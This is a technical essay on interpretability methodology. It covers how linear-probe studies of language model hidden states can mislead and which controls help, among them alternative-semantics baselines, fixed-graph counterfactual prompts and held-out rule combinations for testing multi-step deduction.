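Controls can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for different types of reasoning. They used 250 questions each from LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction, which means choosing the best explanation. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy.

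They then tried to remove the effects of format by predicting each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, subtracting the prediction and training the probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

However, every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so each dataset matched exactly one reasoning type. Predicting hidden states from the dataset therefore means estimating the average state for each reasoning type. Subtracting those averages leaves all three types with essentially the same mean, so a linear probe can no longer separate them.

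Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance whatever caused the separation. If the model had an internal switch for deduction, it would be on for LogiQA and off for the other datasets, so the subtraction would remove it along with the format. The drop to chance doesn't show that format caused the separation, because this design can't identify the cause.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the subtraction may remove a genuine signal. They left for future work a milder test that removes only the number of options and the response length. Their probe separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly even though both have four options, which suggests that the number of options isn't the whole explanation. But the datasets also differ in subject and style, so this result doesn't establish a difference in reasoning.

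A steering experiment was inconclusive. The researchers pushed the model's hidden states from one reasoning type towards another on questions it had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 31.7% for random pushes. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 questions and could easily have missed a real effect.

A better approach is to compare examples that lack the unwanted difference. *Why2Speak*, which probes a model's decision whether to join a conversation, compares examples within the same type of conversation. In these comparisons, the probe's AUROC before the model had reasoned was 0.664, close to the 0.631 of a baseline that used only the text. For a version of the model trained to decide immediately, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 and the baseline's was 0.621. That gap is good evidence of a decision inside the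 model, but this is unsurprising because the model was about to output the decision.

Proof-tree studies face the same difficulty if every prompt with a connected chain of rules also has a fact that triggers the chain. Hou and colleagues' sample was like this because they left out questions without a proof. Subtracting the premise graph could also remove the signs of a derivation, but leaving it in would let a probe succeed by detecting the graph alone. To separate the graph from the derivation, researchers need prompts in which the conclusions change but the graph stays the same.

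## A test that keeps the text and changes its meaning

To find out whether the model or the probe supplies the meaning, researchers need labels that change what a text means but keep its structure. Jin and Rinard (2024) devised an alternative-semantics control with such labels in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They left the text and the model's hidden states unchanged, gave the words new meanings, and trained a second probe to predict what followed from those meanings.

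### A robot on a grid

The texts were programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. The researchers used five commands: move, turn right, turn left, put marker and pick marker. The programs had no loops or conditions, so each command took the robot from one state to the next.

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids, each with its final grid, and then the program, but left out the grids in between. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict these texts. When given five new pairs of grids, the model wrote a program that worked on all five pairs 92.4% of the time.

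Before the model wrote each command, the researchers saved its hidden state, averaged over all layers. The probes used this average to predict three things about the robot after that command: which way it faced, where it stood relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. One probe was linear, one had a single hidden layer, and one had two hidden layers.

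In the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, about 10% of which worked. In the last quarter, its success rate rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probes' scores rose with it. Recall of the training data can't fully explain the scores. The shortest training program had six commands, so the training text never showed the robot's state after only one to five. Yet at those points the two-layer probe got the robot's direction right 87% to 89% of the time. The linear probe was best at direction after exactly six commands, which suggests some recall.

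### Reassigning the commands

None of this excludes the input-record hypothesis, which Jin and Rinard call the "syntactic record" hypothesis. It holds that the hidden states contain only the grids from the prompt and a list of the commands so far, and that the probe learns to carry out those commands. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares such a probe to a forensic analyst who finds the raw instructions in a pile of data and follows them.

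The test has five steps:

1. Let the model write a program and save its hidden states.
2. Reassign what each command does.
3. Run the same program from the same starting grid with the new meanings, and record the robot's new states.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old hidden states.
5. Compare its score with the original probe's.

If the hidden states contain only a record, the new probe should do about as well as the original one, because it can learn to carry out the commands in the new way. If they also contain the robot's actual state, the original probe has an advantage.

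Jin and Rinard tried two sets of new meanings, which they called "flip" and "adversarial":

| Command in the program | Meaning under flip | Meaning under adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | Turn left | Move |
| Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| Move | Move | Turn left |
| Pick marker | Pick marker | Turn right |
| Put marker | Put marker | Turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". With the original meanings, the robot ends up one space to the east, facing east. Under flip, it ends up one space to the west, facing west. Under adversarial, it moves one space north and then turns to face west.

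The researchers set two conditions for a valid control. The new meanings must come from the existing ones, so no command can mean something like "jump three spaces diagonally". The change must also preserve how commands combine, so the robot still carries them out one at a time and in order. Without these conditions, the new language might be harder to learn, and a lower score would not be evidence about the model.

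### What the gaps show

These are the scores at the end of training for the robot's state after the command that the model was about to write:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All three probes did worse with the changed meanings, and these gaps are the evidence that the model supplied some of the meaning. The raw scores are much weaker evidence, because the two-layer probe reached 76.1 in a language the model had never encountered. That is far above guessing, and the same kind of probe scored 48.8 in a related experiment where the labels depended on three random commands the model hadn't yet read. Someone who saw only the results with the changed meanings might have concluded that the model understood the new language.

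The adversarial scores also show that the hidden states hold a record of the commands. The robot's true state alone wouldn't produce those scores, because putting down or picking up a marker doesn't move or turn the robot in the original language but does turn it in the adversarial one. The dispute is therefore over whether the hidden states contain anything besides this record.

A more powerful probe can make better use of the record. Adding a second hidden layer to the probe raises the adversarial score by 9.4 points and the original score by only 3.2, which halves the gap between them.

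Flip produces smaller gaps because the flipped path is a mirror image of the original, as long as no obstacle gets in the way. A probe that finds "one space east" in the hidden state can learn to answer "one space west", but it also needs the robot's starting direction, which determines the axis of reflection. A linear probe can't easily combine the two, which may be why its flip gap of 5.9 points is the largest. A small flip gap is therefore ambiguous, because we would expect one whether the hidden states contained only a record or contained the robot's true state and the probe reflected it.

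Jin and Rinard also tested whether the gaps grew as the model got better at writing programs. They tested the current state, two earlier states and two later ones, which gives 30 gaps across the three probes and two sets of meanings. Of these, 25 were significantly associated with the model's success rate. The five exceptions are the two-layer probe's adversarial gaps for the current state and both earlier ones, including the 6.2-point gap in the table (p = 0.169), and the one-layer probe's flip gaps for both earlier states. The two-layer probe's flip gap for the current state was only 1.7 points but was significantly associated with success (p = 0.011).

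These tests provide limited evidence. They use about nine snapshots of a single training run, so they don't show how much the gaps would vary if the researchers trained the model again. Also, two quantities that both rise late in training will correlate even if they are unrelated.

The flip control worked well early in training. At one point, the model responded to every request with nine "pick marker" commands. The robot never moved, so a probe could score highly by outputting the robot's starting position. In this phase, the probes did about equally well with flipped meanings, so the gap was close to zero.

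### Two weaknesses in the control

Jin and Rinard's follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), criticised their earlier baselines. One problem is that the prompt includes the final grids, which come from running a program with the original meanings. Even a record of the prompt alone would therefore indicate where the robot should end up. The original probe could use this information, but it would be much less useful to a probe for the changed meanings.

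This problem remains even though the gaps are linked to the model's success rate. A final grid shows where the model's program takes the robot only if that program is correct. As the model improves, the final grids become a better guide to the robot's states, and that alone could increase the original probe's advantage.

The other problem is that the adversarial labels may be harder to predict. The table of meanings shows that two of the five commands turn the robot in the original language, while in the adversarial language four turn it and the fifth moves it. If all commands are equally common, a probe given only the starting direction can predict the new direction correctly 60% of the time after one original command, but only 40% of the time after one adversarial command. The adversarial language satisfies the first condition because all its meanings come from the original, but it uses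 some twice and drops others.

Flip avoids this imbalance because it swaps two commands one for one. However, when Jin and Rinard used a left-right swap in the follow-up, the gap was around zero, so the fairer of the two comparisons provides less evidence.

For the test to be sound, the new labels should therefore also be about as hard to predict from a record as the old ones, and the text shouldn't contain results that someone has already worked out with the original meanings.

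The follow-up proposed a stricter definition of a valid baseline, based on a causal model of both how the training texts arise and how the researchers probe for the states behind them. *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (Jin, 2024), a doctoral thesis, presents the original control and its successor as general methods. It still finds strong evidence that the model learned to represent the unseen grids.

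### Programs the model didn't write

In the main experiment, the model wrote the programs itself, but in a logic question it has to read premises that someone else wrote. Two experiments in the appendix of the 2024 paper are closer to this situation.

In one experiment, Jin and Rinard made the model continue with the random program that had produced the grids, regardless of which commands it would have chosen. By the end of training, the probes did worse on these programs than on the model's own, especially for current and future states. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since nobody can fully predict a random command before reading it. But it means that some of the probes' success in the main experiment depended on information in the model about what it was about to write.

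In the other experiment, they also replaced the final grids with empty ones. The model now had a starting grid and a program but no result, much as a reader of a logic problem has facts and rules but no conclusion. The scores below are for the robot's state after the last command that the model had read:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
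| Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

The original scores were nearly as high as those for the same state in the main experiment, but the flip gap almost disappeared. For the two-layer probe, it was 0.1 points, down from 1.7. Only the linear probe's gap was still significantly associated with the model's success rate.

We would expect this if the final grids had caused much of the earlier flip gap. It doesn't prove that they did, because the experiment changed both the grids and the source of the programs, and the model had never seen empty final grids in training. Jin and Rinard point out that flip is a very demanding baseline, since a probe can often reflect the original path.

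The adversarial gaps remained large, and they can't come from the final grids. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model can interpret a program without seeing its result. But the harder labels could still explain the gaps. For the linear probe, the gap came mostly from the robot's direction, where it was 9 to 25 points after each of the first five commands, compared with 1 to 5 points for position and close to zero for obstacles. Direction is harder to follow in the adversarial language because it has many turns.

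### Later uses of the idea

Researchers have cited the robot result more readily than they have adopted its control. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) cite it as a reason to expect that coding agents represent the programs they edit. They trained linear probes on 22,714 runs in which two models worked on real software. The probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and predicted the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance.

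The only control for the probes was to shuffle the labels, which brought the scores down to chance but does not rule out the input-record hypothesis. An agent runs tests and reads the results as it works, so a record of its text could contain a good deal of information about whether the code is correct. Reassigning meanings would be difficult here because, if "+" meant subtraction, almost every program would fail its tests and the labels would barely vary.

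In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted 11 models with programs in a small version of C and formal rules for running them. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" subtracted and "−" added. Accuracy reached 90% with the usual meanings but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when they changed the meanings and made the programs more complex.

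The models in that study can use the new rules, so their hidden states may change too. The results show how well models from 2025 could follow an unfamiliar meaning, but not whether a probe had supplied the familiar one. Jin and Rinard's test works only because the model never learns that the meanings have changed.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studied a problem closer to proof trees, in which the prompt states all the rules of a small symbolic world. It tested whether a model's hidden states represent the path the model doesn't choose. In the first test, a probe identified the unchosen paths in both worlds of a pair only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. An exploratory test revealed that a probe could take another shortcut by identifying the chosen path and inferring the other by elimination.

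Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice and its vectors for the two remaining candidates were identical bit for bit, but a different candidate led onwards. A decoder that used only those vectors and the choice would give the same answer for both worlds, so it could be right at most half the time. The probe, which also had other information, scored 52.1%, not significantly better than chance. Sion doesn't conclude that the model lacks such representations. The design is useful because it removes a specific shortcut by construction, whereas reassigning meanings relies on the old and new labels being equally hard.

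*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly requires anyone who credits a network with a "world model" to check that the supposed model isn't a trivial consequence of the network's data or task.

### From commands to rules

In a logic problem, the stated facts correspond to the robot test's starting grid, the rules to its commands, and the derived facts to the states that the text leaves out. For example, the rule "Red people are kind" changes a state in which Anne is red into one in which she is also kind. Researchers could save a model's hidden states for such a prompt, give the rules different meanings, work out the new conclusions, and train a new probe on them.

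A logic prompt even has an advantage, since it doesn't normally state the final result. To keep that advantage, researchers would have to probe before the model writes its answer, and they couldn't supply the derived facts as Zhong and colleagues did. If they did, the two probes would have to read different sentences, because different facts would follow under the new reading.

Other parts of the test carry over less well. Keeping track of the robot helped the robot model choose commands that would lead to the final grid. A model that reads premises doesn't choose them, and may not work anything out until it reaches the question. The experiment without final grids is a better guide to this case, and its flip comparison found almost nothing.

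Commands and rules also differ in when they take effect. Each command takes effect once, at its place in the program, so the robot always has a current state. Rules can appear in any order, and some never apply. If "Kind people are smart" comes before "Anne is red", nothing follows about Anne when the model reads the rule. Researchers would have to probe at the end of the premises, when the full set of conclusions is fixed.

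The robot model had also seen only one meaning for each command. General language models learn from text by people who sometimes make mistakes, such as reading "if" as "if and only if". A model might represent the conclusions of a mistaken reading alongside the correct ones, which would shrink the gap even if the model had derived both sets.

It is an open question whether the model uses its representation of the grid to solve the task. MIT News quotes Rinard as saying that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question", and the same limitation applies to logic.

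A large gap in a logic problem might not indicate a derivation. Suppose the new reading swapped the conclusions of two rules. This would change what follows about Anne, but it would also change which rules link to each other. A model that only searched the original premise graph would then produce a gap, because its search would make the original labels easier to predict, even if it never worked out that Anne is kind. The gap can distinguish derivation from search only if the change in meaning leaves every edge of the premise graph in place.

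## Deduction tests that keep the rule graph and change what follows

Editing the prompt is an easier way to keep every edge in place than changing the meanings of its words. A set of prompts with the same premise graph but different conclusions is a fixed-graph counterfactual. A model that only searches the graph will get the same result for every prompt in the set, but if the model derives the conclusion, its hidden states should differ between prompts where the conclusion is true and those where it is false.

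However, at least one word must differ between the prompts for the conclusion to change, and a probe may detect that word instead of the conclusion.

### Four small edits

Suppose that Anne is red but not big. Each of these edits can change the answer:

| Edit | Example | What stays fixed | Telltale word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fact | "Anne is red" becomes "Anne is not red" | All rules and the links between them | "not" in the fact |
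| Negation in a rule | "Kind people are smart" becomes "Kind people are not smart" | The facts, the other rules and this rule's condition | "not" in the rule |
| "And" against "or" | "Red and big people are kind" becomes "Red or big people are kind" | The facts and the properties in each rule | "and" or "or" |
| Question | "Is Anne smart?" becomes "Is Anne quiet?" | Every premise, word for word | The property in the question |

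The first two edits keep the graph only under certain conditions. "Anne is not red" still links to the rule about red people if a link requires only the same property, but not if it also requires the same truth value. Negation is safest in the last rule of a chain, because an earlier negation such as "Red people are not kind" would stop the rule about kind people from applying to Anne.

Changing the question leaves the premise graph unchanged but changes the proof tree. Researchers have to probe after the point where the questions differ, because earlier hidden states are the same for both prompts.

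Telltale words can affect a model's hidden states far from where they occur. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, made copies of maths questions that differed in a single token, then read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A probe that compared the copies identified a changed digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, against 10% for guessing. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified the digit only 12% to 27% of the time. In a fourth model, Ouro-1.4B, the comparing probe identified a colour word in an irrelevant sentence at least 99% of the time. Information about a "not" in a rule may therefore still be present in the hidden state where the model answers, even if an ordinary probe can't find it.

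A telltale feature can be a number rather than a word. In a pilot for the study of unchosen paths, Sion found that the state the probe had to identify was always the one with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program that looked for the smallest number would have been right in all 300 worlds, so Sion chose a different target before recording any hidden states.

Significance tests don't detect this kind of problem. In the study of reasoning types by Sahoo and colleagues, the probe's perfect score was far above its score with shuffled labels (p < 0.0002), but each type came from its own dataset. A better remedy is to combine edits so that each telltale word occurs equally often with "yes" and "no".

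### A chain that copies or reverses

The following prompt is an illustration, not a published experiment:

> Anne is red. Kind copies red. Smart reverses kind. Quiet copies smart. Is Anne quiet?

"Kind copies red" means that Anne is kind exactly when she is red. "Smart reverses kind" means that she is smart exactly when she is not kind. Anne is therefore kind, not smart and not quiet.

Each of the three links can copy or reverse the truth value of the property before it, which gives eight prompts. A link applies whether that value is true or false, so all eight prompts have the same premise graph. Anne is quiet if the number of reversals is even.

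| Links | Is Anne quiet? | Answer from the rule "yes if at least two links reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| copy, copy, copy | Yes | No (wrong) |
| copy, copy, reverse | No | No |
| copy, reverse, copy | No | No |
| reverse, copy, copy | No | No |
| copy, reverse, reverse | Yes | Yes |
| reverse, copy, reverse | Yes | Yes |
| reverse, reverse, copy | Yes | Yes |
| reverse, reverse, reverse | No | Yes (wrong) |

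A probe for the shape of the tree has the same correct output for all eight prompts, so it can get the same score whether the model works out each property or only matches property names. Even a program that ignored the hidden states and always printed this tree would score perfectly.

A probe for the conclusion is more informative, but its accuracy should be compared with 75%, not 50%. Even if the hidden states record only the link words, a linear probe can give each word a score, add the scores and answer "yes" if the total is above a threshold. The rule in the last column does this and gets six of the eight answers right.

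No linear reading of the link words can do better. To see why, keep the third link as "copy" and write s for the total score:

s(copy, copy) + s(reverse, reverse) = s(copy, reverse) + s(reverse, copy)

The correct answer is "yes" for the two prompts on the left and "no" for the two on the right. If both totals on the left were above the threshold and both on the right were below it, the two sums couldn't be equal. The probe must therefore get at least one of these four prompts wrong. The same argument applies to the four prompts where the third link is "reverse", so the probe makes at least two mistakes overall.

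A probe therefore has to score above 75%. With equal numbers of each prompt, a probe trained in the usual way would give the words no weight and score about 50%, but a slightly uneven sample could push it towards a rule that scores higher. With four links, the score to beat falls to 11 of 16, or 69%.

Beating the bar shows that the hidden states combine the link words, but not that the model derived the conclusion. In arithmetic problems, Merin found that probes could read four random functions of the two input numbers 99% to 100% of the time just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate result. They could read the sum and the difference about as well. The hidden state identified the pair of numbers, so a probe could learn any function of the pair. Similarly, if the hidden states had a separate code for each of the eight combinations of links, a linear probe could learn all eight answers without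 the model having worked out any of them.

### Holding out combinations

Researchers can address this problem by testing the probe on combinations that it didn't see in training. Take a chain of two links that starts with "Anne is red" and ends with "Is Anne smart?":

| Links | Used for | Correct answer | Linear reader of link words | Reader of a derived truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy, copy | Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
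| copy, reverse | Training | No | No | No |
| reverse, reverse | Testing | Yes | No | Yes |
| reverse, copy | Testing | No | Yes | No |

In training, the first link is always "copy" and the second decides the answer. A linear classifier that reads the link words therefore learns to answer "yes" when the second word is "copy", and gets both test prompts wrong. If the hidden states contain the truth value of "Anne is smart" in a consistent form, a probe that reads this value gets both right. Separate hidden-state codes for each combination of links wouldn't help, because the codes for the two test combinations don't appear in the probe's training data.

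Even if the unfamiliar word "reverse" in the first link shifts the word reader's score, it shifts the score by the same amount on both test prompts. The word reader might then get one prompt right, but it can't get both right.

A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a success. The second link word and the conclusion always agree in training, so a probe may rely on the word even if the hidden states also contain the conclusion. Including training prompts where Anne is not red would help, because the second link word alone would then no longer predict the answer.

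One perfect score is also weak evidence because there are only two test combinations. Sion points out that a reader with no real information can get both members of a pair right half the time, not a quarter, by always giving them opposite answers. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with different property names and with all four ways of splitting the combinations (holding either link fixed at either value in training).

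Random splits don't provide this test. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on a random 80% of the data to predict the final truth value in PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems. A random split of the copy-and-reverse prompts would normally put every combination in both halves, so it would test the probe on new examples but not on new combinations of rules.

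### Reaching the conclusion without the steps

A probe that passes the held-out test still doesn't show that the model followed the chain. The answer depends only on whether the number of reversals is even, so a model could get it by counting the word "reverses" without working out whether Anne is kind.

Models can take such shortcuts. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models that keep track of three objects as a sequence of moves rearranges them. There are six arrangements, three even and three odd. In some models, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if the hidden states showed only whether the arrangement was even or odd. The paper takes this as evidence that these models compute the even-or-odd part in parallel, not one move at a time.

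Probing for the intermediate properties as well would make counting less useful in this example. The starting fact would also have to vary, because otherwise the first link word alone reveals whether Anne is kind.

The other is to use links whose order matters. Suppose each node has one of three colours. One type of link changes the colour to the next in the cycle red, green, blue, and the other swaps red and blue. Starting from red, applying the cycle link and then the swap gives green, but applying the swap first gives red. The prompts for the two orders contain the same words, so word counts can't distinguish them.

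A puzzle in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, has the same form as the copy-and-reverse chain. It gives whether one person tells the truth or lies, followed by what others say about one another. If Bea says that Al tells the truth, she is truthful exactly when he is, and if she says that he lies, she is truthful exactly when he isn't.

The new questions in that collection ask about the last person in the chain and an earlier one. The designers expect a model to be more likely to get the last person wrong if it gets the earlier one wrong. That pattern would fit a model that works along the chain, but a difficult puzzle could also cause both mistakes.

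### Why swapping the two words doesn't work as a control

An obvious equivalent of Jin and Rinard's robot test would be to swap the meanings of "copies" and "reverses" and then retrain the probe.

With three links, a prompt that had r reversals now has 3 − r. This switches the number of reversals between even and odd, so every answer changes to its opposite. A retrained probe can do exactly as well as before by reversing the sign of its weights, so the gap is zero whether or not the hidden states contain a derived truth value.

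With two links, the swap changes no answers. The intermediate properties have the same problem, since the truth value of each one either stays the same in every prompt or changes in every prompt.

Giving only one word a new meaning creates a different problem, because the new labels can be easier to predict, which could hide a real advantage for the original probe. Suppose "reverses" now means that the next property is always false, while "copies" keeps its meaning. Anne is then quiet only if all three links copy. A linear reader of link words can get all eight of these answers right, compared with six of the original ones. Changing the prompt and holding out combinations avoids these problems because the words keep their usual meanings.

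### Small edits to rules in RobustLR

Researchers used small logical edits to test models' answers well before they applied similar ideas to hidden states. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) starts from short sets of facts and rules and adds a condition to a rule that the proof needs. For example, one problem states that Charlie is tall and that Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so Erin is kind. Nothing follows about Erin if the rule is changed to require that Charlie be "tall and round", but she can still be proved kind if it requires "tall or round".

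The last two versions form a fixed-graph pair because they differ only in whether the rule uses "and" or "or". The original problem has a smaller graph because it lacks the condition about being round. Other edits add a fact about the new condition or negate the rule's conclusion.

The researchers trained four models on similar problems and tested them on both ordinary and edited ones. GPT-3 received only solved examples in its prompt and answered a sample of the edited problems. The scores below combine precision and recall for each answer, weighted by how often the answer occurs, and 1 is perfect:

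| Answered by | Ordinary problems | Edited problems |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 | Not tested | 0.36 |
| Three computer science students | Not tested | 0.88 |

These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. They do show how misleading a near-perfect score on ordinary problems can be, since RoBERTa-Large got almost everything right until a small edit changed which conclusions followed.

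Negation was the hardest operation for the models, and "and" was harder than "or". When the researchers removed the answer "unknown" from both training and testing, RoBERTa-Large's score on the edited problems rose from 0.47 to 0.83. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to have been in recognising when nothing follows. A model that only matches words would have the same difficulty, since the rule still mentions both Charlie's height and Erin's kindness.

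Sanyal and colleagues also rewrote rules without changing what follows from them. T5-11B scored 0.83 on these problems, much closer to the students' 0.91. But a model could do well on them by ignoring the rewriting, because the correct answer stayed the same. This makes them a weaker test than edits that change the answer.

In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B write out a graph of which variables cause which, and then use it to judge a claim. When they hid the original problem and, instead of keeping the graph fixed, replaced it with one that made the opposite answer correct, the model switched to that answer in 90% of cases. The model evidently used the written graph, but this experiment can't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of its conclusion because both change together.

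### The same statements with a different question

Changing only the question gives the control closest in wording to the original, because every premise stays the same. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used this edit to test whether a probe detects the connection between two words or only their presence.

Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens, and ended with a question about which action went with one of the nouns. The pairs were random in each prompt, so a model couldn't have learned them in training. A linear probe at the last token of the question predicted the correct action from a pool of 25.

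For the control, the researchers kept the pairs and their order and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that detected only which actions were present, or which came last, would have an accuracy of one in eight, or 0.125. The probe's actual accuracy ranged from 0.11 for Pythia-410M to 0.98 for Qwen2.5-14B, and exceeded 0.125 in 15 of 16 models.

The highest scores are the least surprising, because the probe may only have read the answer that Qwen2.5-14B was about to give. The probe reads the hidden state just before the answer, and the model answered correctly 98% of the time.

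The models' mistakes are more informative. Fourteen models made enough of them to analyse, and on the questions they got wrong, the probe was right 32% of the time on average and 65% of the time for OPT-1.3B. When the probe was right, the hidden states contained the correct pairing although the model didn't give it as the answer.

A separate version with four pairs tested whether the probe switched to the new answer when the noun in the question changed. In the four models tested, the probe predicted the new noun's action 73% to 87% of the time and the original noun's action 10% to 13% of the time, against a baseline of 25%.

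This experiment tests binding, or keeping track of which words belong together. It doesn't test chaining, because the correct action is next to its noun in the prompt and the model doesn't have to combine statements. The probe also did much worse when a later instruction replaced one of the pairings. Its accuracy was then close to the baseline on questions the models got wrong. Replacing a pairing is still simpler than deriving a new fact, so success at binding is weak evidence for success at chaining.

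The same control could test a chain. Researchers could state the copy-and-reverse links once and then ask whether Anne is kind, smart or quiet. They would also have to vary the links so that the answer for each property was not always the same.

### The closest studies of multi-step deduction

No published study appears to have used a fixed-graph design to test a model's hidden states during multi-step deduction. The closest work on deduction is *A Implies B*, although its problems need only one rule and its main experiments don't probe for derived facts. *A Implies B* varied the question, the facts, and whether a rule used "and" or "or". In Gemma-2-27B, some attention heads attended particularly to those two words and strongly influenced the answer.

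They also found that the pretrained models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question. Small three-layer models trained only on these problems behaved differently, and the researchers could decode part of the answer from their second layer. A probe at the end of the premises might therefore miss a derivation that a pretrained model begins only after reading the question.

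Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, probed hidden states for truth, but for inferences with little or no chaining. One prompt describes a picture of children playing in water and then says that the children are wet. The researchers marked the first statement as "correct" or "incorrect", or replaced it with an unrelated statement or random characters. The probes' outputs for the second statement generally changed with the first, but they also often changed after irrelevant edits.

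A change in a truth probe's output doesn't by itself show that the model derived the answer, so tests with chains should also change a link that doesn't affect the question, such as one in a separate chain about another person. If the output changes as much as it does for a relevant link, the probe is probably responding to the edit itself.

Merin comes closest to testing unwritten intermediate results on a fixed graph, though with arithmetic problems rather than deduction. In one set, someone starts with a stickers, gains b more and then uses c of them. The answer is a + b − c, and the prompt doesn't state the intermediate result a + b. In the matching problems, someone takes b stickers away instead, which changes the intermediate result to a − b but keeps the steps in the same order.

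Merin measured how much of the variation in the hidden states each possible result explained, after removing what the inputs and the answer's digit could explain. A model might represent sums more clearly than differences in every problem, so the test averages the advantage of the correct result over both kinds:

I = ½ [(V₊(a + b) − V₊(a − b)) + (V₋(a − b) − V₋(a + b))]

V₊ is the share of variation explained in addition problems, and V₋ is the share in subtraction problems. A fixed preference for sums raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels.

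In Ouro-1.4B, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variation in addition problems, and a − b explained 0.4%. In subtraction problems, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%. The correct result explained more in both cases. Its average lead, divided by the average share it explained, gives I = 0.63. Merin had set the threshold at 0.30 after testing artificial hidden states that mixed the inputs without computing the result.

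The signal is small and has another possible explanation. The model was already writing the answer when Merin measured the signal. If the hidden states contain both a + b − c and c, adding them gives a + b, even if the model never calculated a + b as a separate step. The test was inconclusive before the model had read c. It was also inconclusive for two-step problems in Qwen2.5-7B, at every position tested before the model wrote the intermediate result or the answer.

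Copy-and-reverse chains have the same ambiguity. If a model has the final conclusion and the last link, a probe may undo that link and recover the property before it. Researchers could avoid this by probing before the last link appears, but the model may not derive anything until it gets the question.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses chains of facts about invented words and changes one fact for each step. It prompts the model to write out every intermediate result, so it doesn't test unwritten derivations.

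The most direct evidence from chained rules comes from Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained small models, with 8 to 128 layers, to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Some features of the original problems correlated with the answer, such as the number of times the queried property occurred (a correlation of 0.43). The researchers added pairs of very similar problems with opposite answers, which lowered this correlation to 0.08.

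They then tested whether the hidden states showed which intermediate properties were provable. Provability was easier to decode in models with more layers. On problems of up to six steps, the longest in training, the deepest models also answered about as well without writing out their steps as with them. A search that ignores the starting facts can't determine which properties are provable, so the result favours derivation over that kind of search.

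However, the researchers made each pair by adding and removing facts or rules, so the premise graph changed with the answer. They acknowledge that the pairs don't remove every structural clue. The models also had features that ordinary language models lack, including extra input labels marking facts, conditions and conclusions. To rule out the remaining clues, researchers could repeat the probing with chains in which only the link words change, and test the probes on combinations left out of their training.

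## Whether the model uses the structure, and for what

A probe that passed every test so far would show only that a model's hidden states contain a conclusion. To find out whether the model uses that conclusion, researchers have to change the model's internals and see what happens to the answer. Head pruning, graph steering and deleting probe directions all do this, but they are better at showing that a part of the model matters than at showing what the model uses it for.

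### A map from a random walk

A model can represent a graph in detail without necessarily using that representation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk of up to 1,400 words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt never described the grid, and the model had to predict a word that could come next.

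The researchers averaged each word's recent hidden states and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. After a long enough walk, the plot for layer 26 of 32 looked like the grid. They measured the match with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the average hidden state of word i. Low energy means neighbours have similar hidden states. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved sharply, so Park and colleagues concluded that the map makes the predictions possible.

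They also tested causation by shifting the current word's hidden state along the two components to the place of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift and 16% with a random vector. Using three components raised the figure to 68%. They describe the causal relationship as strong but incomplete.

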